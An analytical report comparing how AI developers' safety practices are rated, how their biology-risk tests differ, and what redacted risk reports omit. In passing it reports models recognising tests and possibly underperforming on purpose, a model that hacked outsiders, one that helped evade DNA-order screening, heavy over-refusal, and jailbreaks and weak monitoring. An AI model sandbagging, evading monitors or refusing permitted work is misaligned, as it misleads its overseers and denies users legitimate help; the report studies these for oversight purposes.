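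No developer scored above a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". The three leaders scored above the rest mainly for their research and their support for outside researchers.

On **governance**, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. Reviewers marked Meta down for enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticising the company. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral all got an F. Reviewers had little information about these three companies and disagreed about how to interpret that. Some found little to evaluate, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation there.

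Anthropic got its best grade, a B+, for information sharing. It was the only company to publish both its system prompt (the standing instructions its chatbot receives) and a description of how its models should behave. But this domain also measures things other than openness. One of its ten indicators is whether the company answered the institute's own survey, and another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

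The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. As with the transparency index, this may be because careful companies are more willing to answer questions, or because reviewers could give credit for the information in the answers.

The main weakness of the institute's method is that companies control most of the evidence. The institute says this makes it "difficult to distinguish between poor transparency and poor strategy and implementation". Mistral's F for risk assessment might mean that the company barely tests its models, or that it tests them and publishes little. The institute also has to assume that official reports are true. It couldn't grade how well companies protect their model weights from theft, because they rarely disclose what they spend on security.

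The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential. This probably helps experts be blunt, but outsiders can't tell whether a C means that everyone thought a company was mediocre or that some thought it was good and others terrible. Professional sustainability raters often disagree about the same company, so it would be useful to know how much these experts agreed.

Mistral objects that the index penalises companies that release their model weights, because their customers decide how to adapt the models and which safety controls to add (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). This is a reasonable complaint about one indicator, which measures whether a company prevents customers from removing safeguards through further training. A company that gives away the weights can hardly do that, but it can still publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing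 policy. Mistral also scored only 18 on the transparency index, where companies with open models do better on average, although Wan and colleagues assessed one of its closed models.

### Rating promises

SaferAI, a research non-profit, rates only companies' safety frameworks. It assesses how a company identifies risks, whether it turns its tolerance for risk into measurable thresholds, what it does to reduce the risks, and who inside the company is responsible. A framework that says "we will add safeguards if testers find significant danger" would do worse on thresholds than one that specifies a test and a score. These ratings help readers judge whether a promise is precise enough to check, but a company can write an excellent framework and not follow it.

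SaferAI's ratings and the Safety Index are not independent. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's four headings for the Index's safety-frameworks domain and based its evidence partly on material from SaferAI, although its own experts did the grading. If both organisations rank the same company's framework first, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent ratings would be.

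Another approach is to check whether companies kept their promises. In 2025 Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on their voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They found the least evidence that companies had kept the commitment to protect model weights. Wan and colleagues report that 11 of the 16 had published nothing about it by the end of 2024.

Wan and colleagues later found that 8 of the 13 companies in their index disclosed such protections, partly because the index had prompted some of them to. The two studies covered different sets of companies, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But a company that first described its protections in 2025 may well have had them in 2024, in which case its score for keeping the promise would have risen without any change in its security.

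### How closely the two rankings agree

Eight companies appear in both the Transparency Index and the Safety Index, counting Google and Google DeepMind as one company and Alibaba and Alibaba Cloud as another.

| Company | Transparency score | Transparency rank | Safety score | Safety rank | Difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 1 | 2.66 | 1 | 0 |
| Google | 41 | 2 | 2.01 | 3 | 1 |
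| OpenAI | 35 | 3 | 2.28 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 4 | 0.47 | 7 | 3 |
| Meta | 31 | 5 | 1.32 | 4 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 6 | 0.87 | 5 | 1 |
| Mistral | 18 | 7 | 0.33 | 8 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | 8 | 0.65 | 6 | 2 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are. It is 1 if they are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The formula uses the sum of the squared differences in rank, which here is 0 + 1 + 1 + 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 18. With eight companies, the correlation is 1 − (6 × 18) / (8 × 63), or 0.79.

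This is fairly strong agreement. Two unrelated rankings of eight companies would match this closely less than one time in twenty. But most of the agreement comes from the gap that separates Anthropic, Google and OpenAI from the other five companies. Among those five, the correlation is only 0.2, so the two indexes give almost no consistent evidence about whether DeepSeek is better than Meta or xAI.

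With so few companies, the correlation depends heavily on which ones are included. It rises to 0.93 without DeepSeek and falls to 0.68 without Anthropic. DeepSeek lowers the correlation because it earned transparency points for releasing a model's weights and details of its architecture and training, but the safety reviewers failed it for having no published safety framework.

The two indexes also cover different periods. Wan and colleagues assessed the flagship models of May 2025, such as Anthropic's Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, while the institute's evidence runs to June 2026. Companies can change rank in less time than that. Between the Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 editions of the Safety Index, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Some of the disagreement between the two indexes may therefore reflect real changes at the companies.

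The agreement is also less impressive because the indexes share some of their evidence. Both sets of researchers read the companies' own system cards and policies, and both give credit for publishing a system prompt, running a bug bounty (a reward for people who report flaws) and naming outside testers. A company can therefore rise in both rankings by publishing one more document.

Removing the information-sharing domain is one way to test how far the safety ranking depends on openness. On the institute's scale, where a B- is worth 2.7 and a D+ 1.3, Anthropic's grades in the other five domains are 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3 and 3.0, which average 2.40. The same calculation gives OpenAI 1.98, Google DeepMind 1.80, Meta 1.00, Alibaba Cloud 0.62, Z.ai 0.48, xAI 0.34, DeepSeek 0.14 and Mistral 0. These figures are slightly too low, because letter grades round the underlying scores down.

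The eight companies stay in the same order, so the correlation with the transparency index is still 0.79. Alibaba Cloud moves ahead of Z.ai, but it also does so with all six domains if one uses letter grades instead of exact scores. The safety ranking therefore does not result simply from giving one-sixth of the marks for sharing information.

However, the other domains also reward publication, so removing one domain leaves most of that reward in place. In risk assessment, one indicator measures how openly a company describes its elicitation. In existential safety, reviewers look for published strategies and research.

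The current-harms domain depends least on what companies write about themselves, since outsiders run the benchmarks and report many of the incidents. Its ranking is noticeably different. Anthropic still leads, but Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, which both failed the risk-assessment domain, are only slightly behind OpenAI and Google DeepMind and well ahead of Meta. The two Chinese companies may be safer than their documents suggest, or American courts and reporters, who uncovered many of the incidents, may pay less attention to Chinese companies. The institute itself considers the current-harms domain an incomplete picture, and the domain measures little about catastrophic risk.

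### Calvin and Amodei on the same record

Anthropic comes first among the companies in both rankings, yet informed people disagree sharply about whether it is responsible. In the October 2026 exchange between Nathan Calvin and Dario Amodei, both knew the company's record well and mostly accepted the same facts. Sneha Revanur, president of Calvin's organisation, Encode, was one of the seven reviewers for the Safety Index.

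The table sets Calvin's nine complaints beside Amodei's answers, as Zvi Mowshowitz summarised them on thezvi.

| Calvin's complaint | Amodei's answer | Facts or standards? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has its own chip-design team, has made deals for $500 billion in computing power, lets Claude lead 26 percent of AI development tasks and spends heavily on speeding up AI research | These four things are ordinary business, and they came before his call for the industry to slow down | Standards. Neither disputes that they happened |
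| It dropped its unilateral commitments to slow or stop | It needed the flexibility | Standards, and a prediction about what pausing alone would achieve |
| It was the first company to write a separate, weaker compliance framework, with nothing binding on internal deployment | It needed the flexibility | Mostly standards. Anyone can check what the framework binds the company to do |
| It told Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were best understood as misconfiguration, not misaligned goals, and later backed away from this | The company could have handled it better | Facts, about what caused the incidents |
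| It commented that "you can't do safety from second place" | The company could have handled it better | Standards, and a prediction about what leading achieves |
| It gave Congress a draft bill that would override much state law and make it very hard for the government to block a model | The company could have handled it better | Facts about what the bill would do, and standards about whether that is acceptable |

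Amodei partly conceded the last three complaints. He took responsibility, but Mowshowitz reads him as thinking that a company that makes as many quick decisions as it should will get some wrong. Calvin could reply that mistakes in lobbying Congress do unusual harm to everyone else.

Amodei also listed actions that he said had cost Anthropic money and improved safety. Besides the California law, the biology filters and the delay of Mythos, he cited his call for government power to block releases, the company's dispute with the Pentagon in February 2026, its support for limits on chip exports to China and its refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled companies. He argued that these outweighed Calvin's list.

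Amodei wrote that Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February but didn't make them generally available until June, when its cybersecurity safeguards were stronger. The release date is public, but readers can't verify his estimate that the company gave up much of a several-month lead. Mowshowitz thought that in several cases other considerations had left Anthropic little choice.

Amodei also said the company had strict biology filters partly because it had seen worrying results in trials of how much its models help people. This seems to contradict the Safety Index's finding that no company had run such trials on its flagship model. Both could be right if the trials used other models or took place later, since Amodei didn't name the models or give dates. More detailed disclosure would settle the question.

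Other items count for or against the company depending on who is judging. Amodei lists the Pentagon dispute as a sacrifice, because Anthropic refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models and lost a contract. The Safety Index's reviewers gave Anthropic some credit for its limits on domestic surveillance, but criticised "questionable military engagements" and a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab that killed many civilians. Amodei thinks export controls let democracies negotiate safety agreements from a stronger position, but someone who thinks they make an agreement with China less likely would not count them as a safety measure.

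The most important disagreement is over Amodei's prediction that a company can raise standards across the industry by showing how to build AI responsibly, and that this works much better if the company is at the frontier. He calls this the "race to the top" and uses it to defend Anthropic's spending and speed. If he is right, the chip team and the computing deals help to make AI safer; otherwise, Anthropic is mostly adding to the race it warns about.

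Anthropic says its rivals adopted similar safety policies soon after it published its own, which is some evidence for his view. But if Anthropic's example can influence other developers, its retreat from its pause pledge can also lower their standards. System cards cannot show how OpenAI or Google would have behaved if Anthropic had stayed small.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement called "MisAnthropic". The center said Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company", according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). It also accused the company of using an image of safety to attract investors, employees and the public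 while quietly weakening its commitments, according to ABC Color's *Científicos y juristas advierten que Anthropic no es segura* (2026).

The signatories included two Nobel laureates, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and people who disagree about how fast AI should advance. Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, also signed, four months after the institute's index ranked Anthropic first.

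Tegmark's signature is consistent with that ranking, because a company can rank first without doing well. Anthropic came first with a C+ overall and a D+ for existential safety. The Future of Life Institute wrote that even the strongest companies were far from adequate. In a comment published with the results, David Krueger, one of its reviewers, called the industry's lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". The ranking may be all that a customer choosing between chatbots needs, but a legislator deciding whether to allow any company to build self-improving AI needs to know whether even the top-ranked company is good enough.

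As Exame's *A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura* (2026) pointed out, the statement makes an accusation about the company's conduct and isn't a technical assessment of its models either. Some of the people behind it also have ties to xAI, a competitor. Igor Babuschkin, who signed it, co-founded xAI, and Wan and colleagues list Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, among the people at xAI who dealt with them over its transparency score. Anthropic, for its part, had an interest in looking safe because it was about to sell shares. None of this shows whether the charges are true, but it is a reason to check them separately.

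In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its commitments by removing its promise to pause unilaterally. The charge that it did so "quietly" is less fair, because it published the new policy.

The charge about lobbying is harder to judge. The Center for AI Safety alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken bills in California and New York, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. Amodei had written in October that the company argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed. The two accounts may concern different bills or clauses. The company's letters to legislators and its proposed amendments would show who is right, but none of the rankings requires a company to publish them.

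Tegmark also told The National that Anthropic warned about self-improving AI in public while boasting to investors in private that it was a competitive advantage. But Anthropic made much the same point publicly in its securities filing, where it described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. The company and its critics therefore agree that this is happening, but not on whether a responsible developer would do it.

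Amodei says Anthropic is holding back. On the day its shares began trading, he compared the company to a driver who could go 200 miles an hour but chooses 90, according to WPXI's *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*. The same article reports that METR found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. Both claims could be true, but readers can't tell how much faster the company could have gone.

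## Can developers' published safety tests be compared?

The easiest things to compare are whether and when a developer published a system card for its model. Developers differed a lot on this in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March without a card, which critics said broke commitments the company had made to the US government and at an international summit. When Google later published one, an AI governance expert called it meager. Google said it would publish a fuller report "once per model family", according to a later Fortune article. Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's, and OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it didn't consider the model to be a frontier model.

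xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) carries a date of 20 August. Contents varied as much as timing. A table in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) credits Anthropic with more than ten chemical and biological evaluations of Claude Opus 4, spread over 16 pages, and DeepSeek with none for R1.

By 2026 the largest developers were mostly publishing cards with their new models. OpenAI published its cards for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 on the days it released the models. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is dated 9 June, the month the company made Mythos-class models generally available. Google produced a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety report for Gemini 4 Argon. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as well as hacking and manipulation.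 California's law now requires large developers to publish something with each new frontier model, so a card on release day is weak evidence of unusual care.

A model may also lack a card because it has not been released. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Someone counting missing cards might mistake that restraint for secrecy.

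### One risk, three developers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all tested for years whether their models can help with biological weapons, so these tests are a good case for checking whether the contents of published safety tests can be compared.

OpenAI asks whether a model reaches its "High" or "Critical" level. A model is High if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. One of the four tests for this level is a set of questions about biological risk that OpenAI developed with Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy. A score of 80 percent indicates, but doesn't prove, that a model has reached High. According to Mowshowitz on thezvi, OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra at High, although its scores on these tests were slightly lower than GPT-6 Astra's.

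OpenAI also had outsiders test the model. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes the company's account of a test in which Sequitur Research asked the model to alter the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory. The work would take weeks in a real laboratory, and the model got no further guidance after it started. OpenAI has not yet set a threshold for a worrying result. Two experts in pandemic science also tried to get ideas for new biological threats from a version without safeguards, and found it weak at producing them. OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public with filters on biology requests.

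Anthropic's first level, CB-1, covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons. Its second, CB-2, covers models that could replace expert researchers or meaningfully speed them up. An outside *Review of the CB Risk Determination* explains that Anthropic already treats Claude Mythos 5.1 and several other models as CB-1, so the company's assessment now focuses on CB-2. In one of its automated CB-2 tests, the model has to design RNA sequences. Anthropic showed its caution most clearly when it released Fable 5. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reports that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked.

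Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "Critical Capability Levels", thresholds at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon had reached some of them, according to Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* (thezvi). He often couldn't tell what the scores in the safety report meant. Google first gave Argon only to trusted cybersecurity partners because of the model's hacking ability (The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*), so the slow release is little evidence about biological risk.

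The table compares the three approaches. Entries marked 2025 describe OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Outside researchers have compared the reports on these three models.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Can readers compare them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Four tests for High, including the Gryphon questions; simulated lab work | Virology troubleshooting for CB-1; RNA design for CB-2 | Virology troubleshooting and other question sets (2025) | Only on the virology test, in the same format |
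| Elicitation | Maximum reasoning effort; some tests on a version without safeguards | Some scores from a version without refusal training | Partly described (2025) | No |
| Human baseline | Given for the virology test (2025) | Given for the virology test (2025) | Not given for the virology test (2025) | Yes, if people and models took the same version |
| Threshold | 80 percent on the Gryphon questions, as an indication | One for each test (2025) | A level of capability, described in words | No |
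| Result | GPT-6.2 Astra is High | Mythos 5.1 is treated as CB-1 | Some thresholds not ruled out for Argon | Only roughly |
| Release decision | Public release with biology filters | Fable 5 launched with nearly all biology queries blocked | Argon went first to cybersecurity partners | The actions, yes; the reasons behind them, less so |

The last row is the most useful for judging conduct. A company that blocks nearly all biology questions loses customers, and anyone with an account can check whether it does. But a reader can't tell from these documents whether Anthropic blocked more than OpenAI because it was more careful, because its model was more dangerous, or because its filters were worse at distinguishing vaccine researchers from attackers.

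### What "High" and "low" refer to

OpenAI and Anthropic could agree on every fact about a model and still publish ratings that appear to conflict. OpenAI's "High" describes what a model could do before safeguards. Anthropic's "low" describes how much risk remains after safeguards, and it usually refers to a different danger, that the model itself will act against its developer's intentions. Anthropic assessed the overall alignment risk from Claude Opus 5 as "very low" and, in the same summary, treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities. OpenAI might well have rated the same model "High".

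The strength of the evidence behind a label also varies. In 2025, OpenAI labelled models High as a precaution, and it acknowledged in one model's card (in a copy kept by ConductAtlas) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model met the definition. In October 2026, it gave the same label to GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model that had passed the High mark on three of four tests. A label can also change while the model is still on sale. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which cites the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI lowered GPT-5's risk rating a few months after release.

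Anthropic's wording for weaker models is even harder to match to other developers' categories. Anthropic considers the help that Claude Sonnet 5 would give an unskilled attacker "limited", with some uncertainty. Neither OpenAI's High nor Google's Critical Capability Level obviously corresponds to "limited".

### The same model, several scores

GPT-Rosalind-6 is close to a natural experiment on how refusals affect test scores. It has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI changed only what it will answer and who may use it (Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026)). On the Gryphon questions, Astra refused 29.2 percent and Rosalind 9.4 percent. OpenAI scored each model on its most common answer over 32 attempts and gave no credit for refusals. Astra scored 63.3 percent and Rosalind 78.3 percent, a 15-point gap that comes from the refusals,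 since the underlying knowledge was the same.

OpenAI then counted each refusal as a correct answer, to estimate what safety training might be hiding. This raised Rosalind's score from below the 80 percent mark to 85.0 percent. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks, uses a third rule and leaves refused questions out. All three rules are reasonable, but comparing scores from different developers requires knowing which rule each one used.

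The format of the questions also matters. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test asks models to troubleshoot laboratory protocols. For its 2025 report on o3, OpenAI used an easier version with one correct choice per question, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 percent. SecureBio later gave both models its recommended version, which requires picking out every correct choice, and o3 scored 44 percent while o1 scored 35 percent. Someone who read only OpenAI's report could have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

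Access to tools can also change a score. On another SecureBio test, World-Class Biology, OpenAI corrected Astra's result from 61.6 to 59.2 percent because SecureBio had run Astra with web search and the comparison models without it. The error was only 2.4 points, but successive flagship models can differ by about as much. GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by roughly three points on the virology test.

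Reasoning effort is harder to standardise, because different settings suit different questions. OpenAI measures dangerous capabilities at maximum effort, to find an upper bound. It runs its everyday safety tests at the lowest setting that customers get, because most use happens there. Both choices are sensible, but a rival that ran everything at medium effort would look less dangerous on the capability tests, and its everyday safety results wouldn't be comparable with OpenAI's either.

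### Tests that stop working

A test saturates when every new model does so well that the scores no longer distinguish them. OpenAI dropped two tests for this reason, both of which measured resistance to malicious instructions hidden in web pages and documents. Astra has already reached 99.99 percent on a related test. OpenAI also warned readers that they should generally not compare scores in its older cards with the new ones, because the graders, data and policies had changed.

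Human baselines saturate in a different way. Experts score 21.6 percent on the virology test, and the best models score about 60. Scoring below experts was once a convenient way to rule out danger, but no leading model scores that low any more. Scoring nearly three times as high as experts on a test doesn't show how much a model would help someone in a laboratory.

The replacements are often small or unfinished. OpenAI's new Bio-Probe asks a model to predict the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments by seven academics. The results can't have leaked into the training data, but 21 is a small sample and no other company has access to the experiments. Anthropic has a slightly different problem. When the outside review of Mythos 5.1 came out, the newest automated CB-2 test the reviewers knew of dated from May 2026, several model releases earlier. They urged the company to develop new tests with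 third parties.

### Models that know they are being tested

A model that recognises it is being tested may behave better than usual or deliberately perform worse. OpenAI found more signs of this recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, and Google reported much more of it in Argon than in earlier Gemini models.

OpenAI's own High-level biology tests showed a slight decline for GPT-6.2, while Sequitur found large improvements. Mowshowitz thinks the model may have noticed that OpenAI was evaluating it and held back. This is possible, but the published evidence doesn't establish it, because the tests measured different skills and SecureBio found a mixture of gains and losses. If he is right, a lower score on a dangerous-capability test could mean that a model is hiding its abilities.

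Readers also can't rank developers by how often their models recognise tests. OpenAI counts cases in which a model writes in its chain of thought about how someone will grade or monitor it, which misses cases in which the model notices the test but doesn't mention it. Two companies could also report different rates because one wrote more realistic tests.

More realistic tests are a partial remedy. OpenAI ran Astra through a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often as with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Tasks like these are harder for a model to recognise as tests, but they come from OpenAI's own work, so outsiders can't repeat the simulation on Claude or Gemini.

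### Attempts at a common yardstick

One approach is to standardise how developers report their tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a checklist of 28 criteria, developed after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. Developers would report, for example, how many questions a test has, who graded it, which safeguards were on and what result would have changed their conclusion. Where details are too dangerous to publish, a developer can show them to an independent organisation and publish that organisation's statement.

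Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the checklist to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of them usually scored each evaluation separately and then settled disagreements with the third, and they sent the results to the companies for comment. On each company's best-documented test, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic 11 of 23 and Google 5 of 19. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by one or more of the companies. No company met the other seven, which included giving an example question, describing elicitation in full and naming the evidence that would have overturned its conclusion.

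Reed and colleagues also showed how much it can matter when a developer leaves out expert scores. Google had compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When the researchers added expert scores, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was arguably level with them on the rest. The comparison was imperfect because the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test than the model had.

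All three helped to write the standard they were applying, and they chose companies that already published more than most. The developers also wrote their reports before the standard existed, so the scores are a starting point and shouldn't count against them. More importantly, STREAM measures how well a company reports its tests, regardless of how good the tests are, so Larkfield could score very well with its 100-question virology quiz.

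Rival developers can also test each other's models. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published results from running their own alignment tests on each other's public models, with some of the outer safeguards relaxed. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than Claude or o3 to cooperate with simulated misuse. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which declined to answer up to 70 percent of the time on questions designed to provoke factual errors. OpenAI's reasoning models answered these questions more often and made more mistakes.

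These results are more credible than self-assessments because neither company had a reason to flatter the other. But OpenAI cautioned against treating them as a direct comparison, since each company knew its own models far better. The exercise also covered models already on the market, so it couldn't show how either company had decided to release them, or what the company would have done if a test had gone badly.

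Shared benchmarks run by one outside organisation come closest to a common scale. SecureBio gives its virology test to many companies' models and scores them all by the same rule. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), four versions of GPT-6.2 Astra scored between about 59 and 62 percent, in the same range as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, so the two companies' models are about equally knowledgeable on this measure. The scores leave out refused questions, so they don't measure how much help an ordinary customer could get.

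SecureBio learned more about OpenAI's conduct from a test that the model failed. On 26 October it received an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with the separate biology filters switched off, and asked the model for help evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Earlier models had refused every such request in pre-release testing, but this one refused only 2.1 percent. SecureBio reported its preliminary findings four days later, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of them. With the filters on, every version blocked the requests. OpenAI had given an outside group enough access to find a weakness, and it fixed that weakness before releasing the model on 17 November. A reader can't tell whether OpenAI would have caught the problem itself, or whether Google or xAI would have responded as quickly.

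Governments can test models from companies that would never cooperate with each other. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. A gap that large is hard to attribute to bias, although the American government isn't a neutral judge of Chinese competitors. The test showed that DeepSeek's safeguards were weak, but not whether DeepSeek had tested them or knew they were weak.

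Outside testers can reach different conclusions about the same model. The UK AI Security Institute rated GPT-6.2 Astra among the best models at hacking, while Irregular, a security company, found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. These findings could both be correct, since a model can be among the best without being better than its predecessor. They would help rank developers only if each tester ran the same tasks on every developer's models.

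### Is it too early to standardise?

Developers' main argument against test standards is that tests go out of date too quickly. Anthropic gave this as a reason for leaving such standards out of its 2025 proposal, and later events support it. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon two weeks after making Argon widely available, according to Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier*. If a committee had taken a year to agree on a virology test, every leading model would have been outscoring the experts on it by the time it was approved.

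Other objections are that a published question can end up in training data and that a full account of elicitation might help attackers or competitors. Reed and colleagues reply that one example question with the pathogen's name removed would reveal very little, and that an independent organisation could check the elicitation in private. McCaslin and colleagues add that staff often test models under intense time pressure. That seems to favour a standard form, since people in a hurry are more likely to leave things out.

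The argument from speed applies to the tests themselves and much less to how developers report them. However new a test is, it helps to know whether web search was on, how refusals were scored and how many questions there were. Developers can also replace a test without losing the comparison with older results. SecureBio gave GPT-6.2 Astra both its original virology test and a newer version with fewer shortcuts, and the model scored about 61 percent on each, which helps readers connect old results to new ones. OpenAI does something similar when it prints earlier models' scores beside the latest one's. The companies have a commercial reason to compare each model with their own previous one, because the new model usually looks better, whereas a comparison with a competitor's model might be less favorable.

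## How much does the public record leave out?

Readers of a published safety report can usually see where the developer removed text, but they would need to read the unredacted version to tell whether the missing text would have changed their minds. METR, the evaluation organisation, has read non-public versions of several Anthropic risk reports since 2025, and its reviews are the best available evidence on how much a public report can differ from the private one.

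### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The figure matters because Anthropic has drawn a line at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. As the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal by then, and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

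Anthropic was less definite in the private version of its report than in the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR then used figures from the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

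At 1.97 times its old speed, a company makes about 23.6 months of progress in 12 months, eleven days short of two years. Nobody can measure research progress precisely enough for that difference to mean anything. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording matched Anthropic's best guess, but it didn't show how close that guess was to two or how unsure the company was.

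METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models it had on 15 July were low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In August, someone who had read only the public text would have concluded that Anthropic had not reached that threshold, while someone who had read the private text would have concluded that it might have. The understatement was numerically tiny, but it came at the one point on the scale where Anthropic had promised to have stronger precautions in place.

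By the autumn, METR's staff were more worried. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR read colleagues' later findings on Anthropic's research speed and wrote that the company seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its policy.

### Withheld examples

Anthropic also raised its rating of misalignment risk to "low" in the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, a METR review published in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that "low" was the best guess, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do much worse. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

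That reason is weak evidence in Anthropic's favour, because a developer with equally limited models and far weaker safeguards might have deserved the same rating. It will also become less reassuring as models improve. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good grounds for withholding them, since a detailed account of where monitoring falls short could help someone evade it. But even a justified redaction can leave readers with too favourable a picture. METR corrected part of the error by reporting that the withheld examples made the monitoring look weaker, though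 readers still don't know how large the error was.

Even the unredacted report was Anthropic's own account. Jurkovic and colleagues, who described their review as relatively lightweight, worked only from that document, so they could not have noticed a problem that Anthropic had left out of both versions.

In both cases the missing material would have made Anthropic look worse. Two cases from one company don't establish a pattern, and Anthropic does publish embarrassing facts. In the same August report it disclosed a long lapse in its filters against biological weapons, which The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* considered more serious than the change in the misalignment rating.

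### A sound conclusion with weak support

In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a report that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR reviewed the argument in May and found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

METR criticised Anthropic's survey of how staff used the model for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. METR noted that it had found in earlier research how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one. More fundamentally, METR thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

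The sample size and the missing response both matter. Suppose a company asks ten randomly chosen employees whether a model could replace a colleague. Even if a quarter of all staff think it could, there is about a 6 percent chance that all ten will say no. If nine say no and one leaves the question blank, the blank may be the only sign of disagreement, and counting it as a "no" would remove that sign.

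METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence that had accumulated since the model's release, including its own evaluations and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field. With only Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed. Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but its argument could have led to a wrong one, so readers should be worried about relying on its next report.

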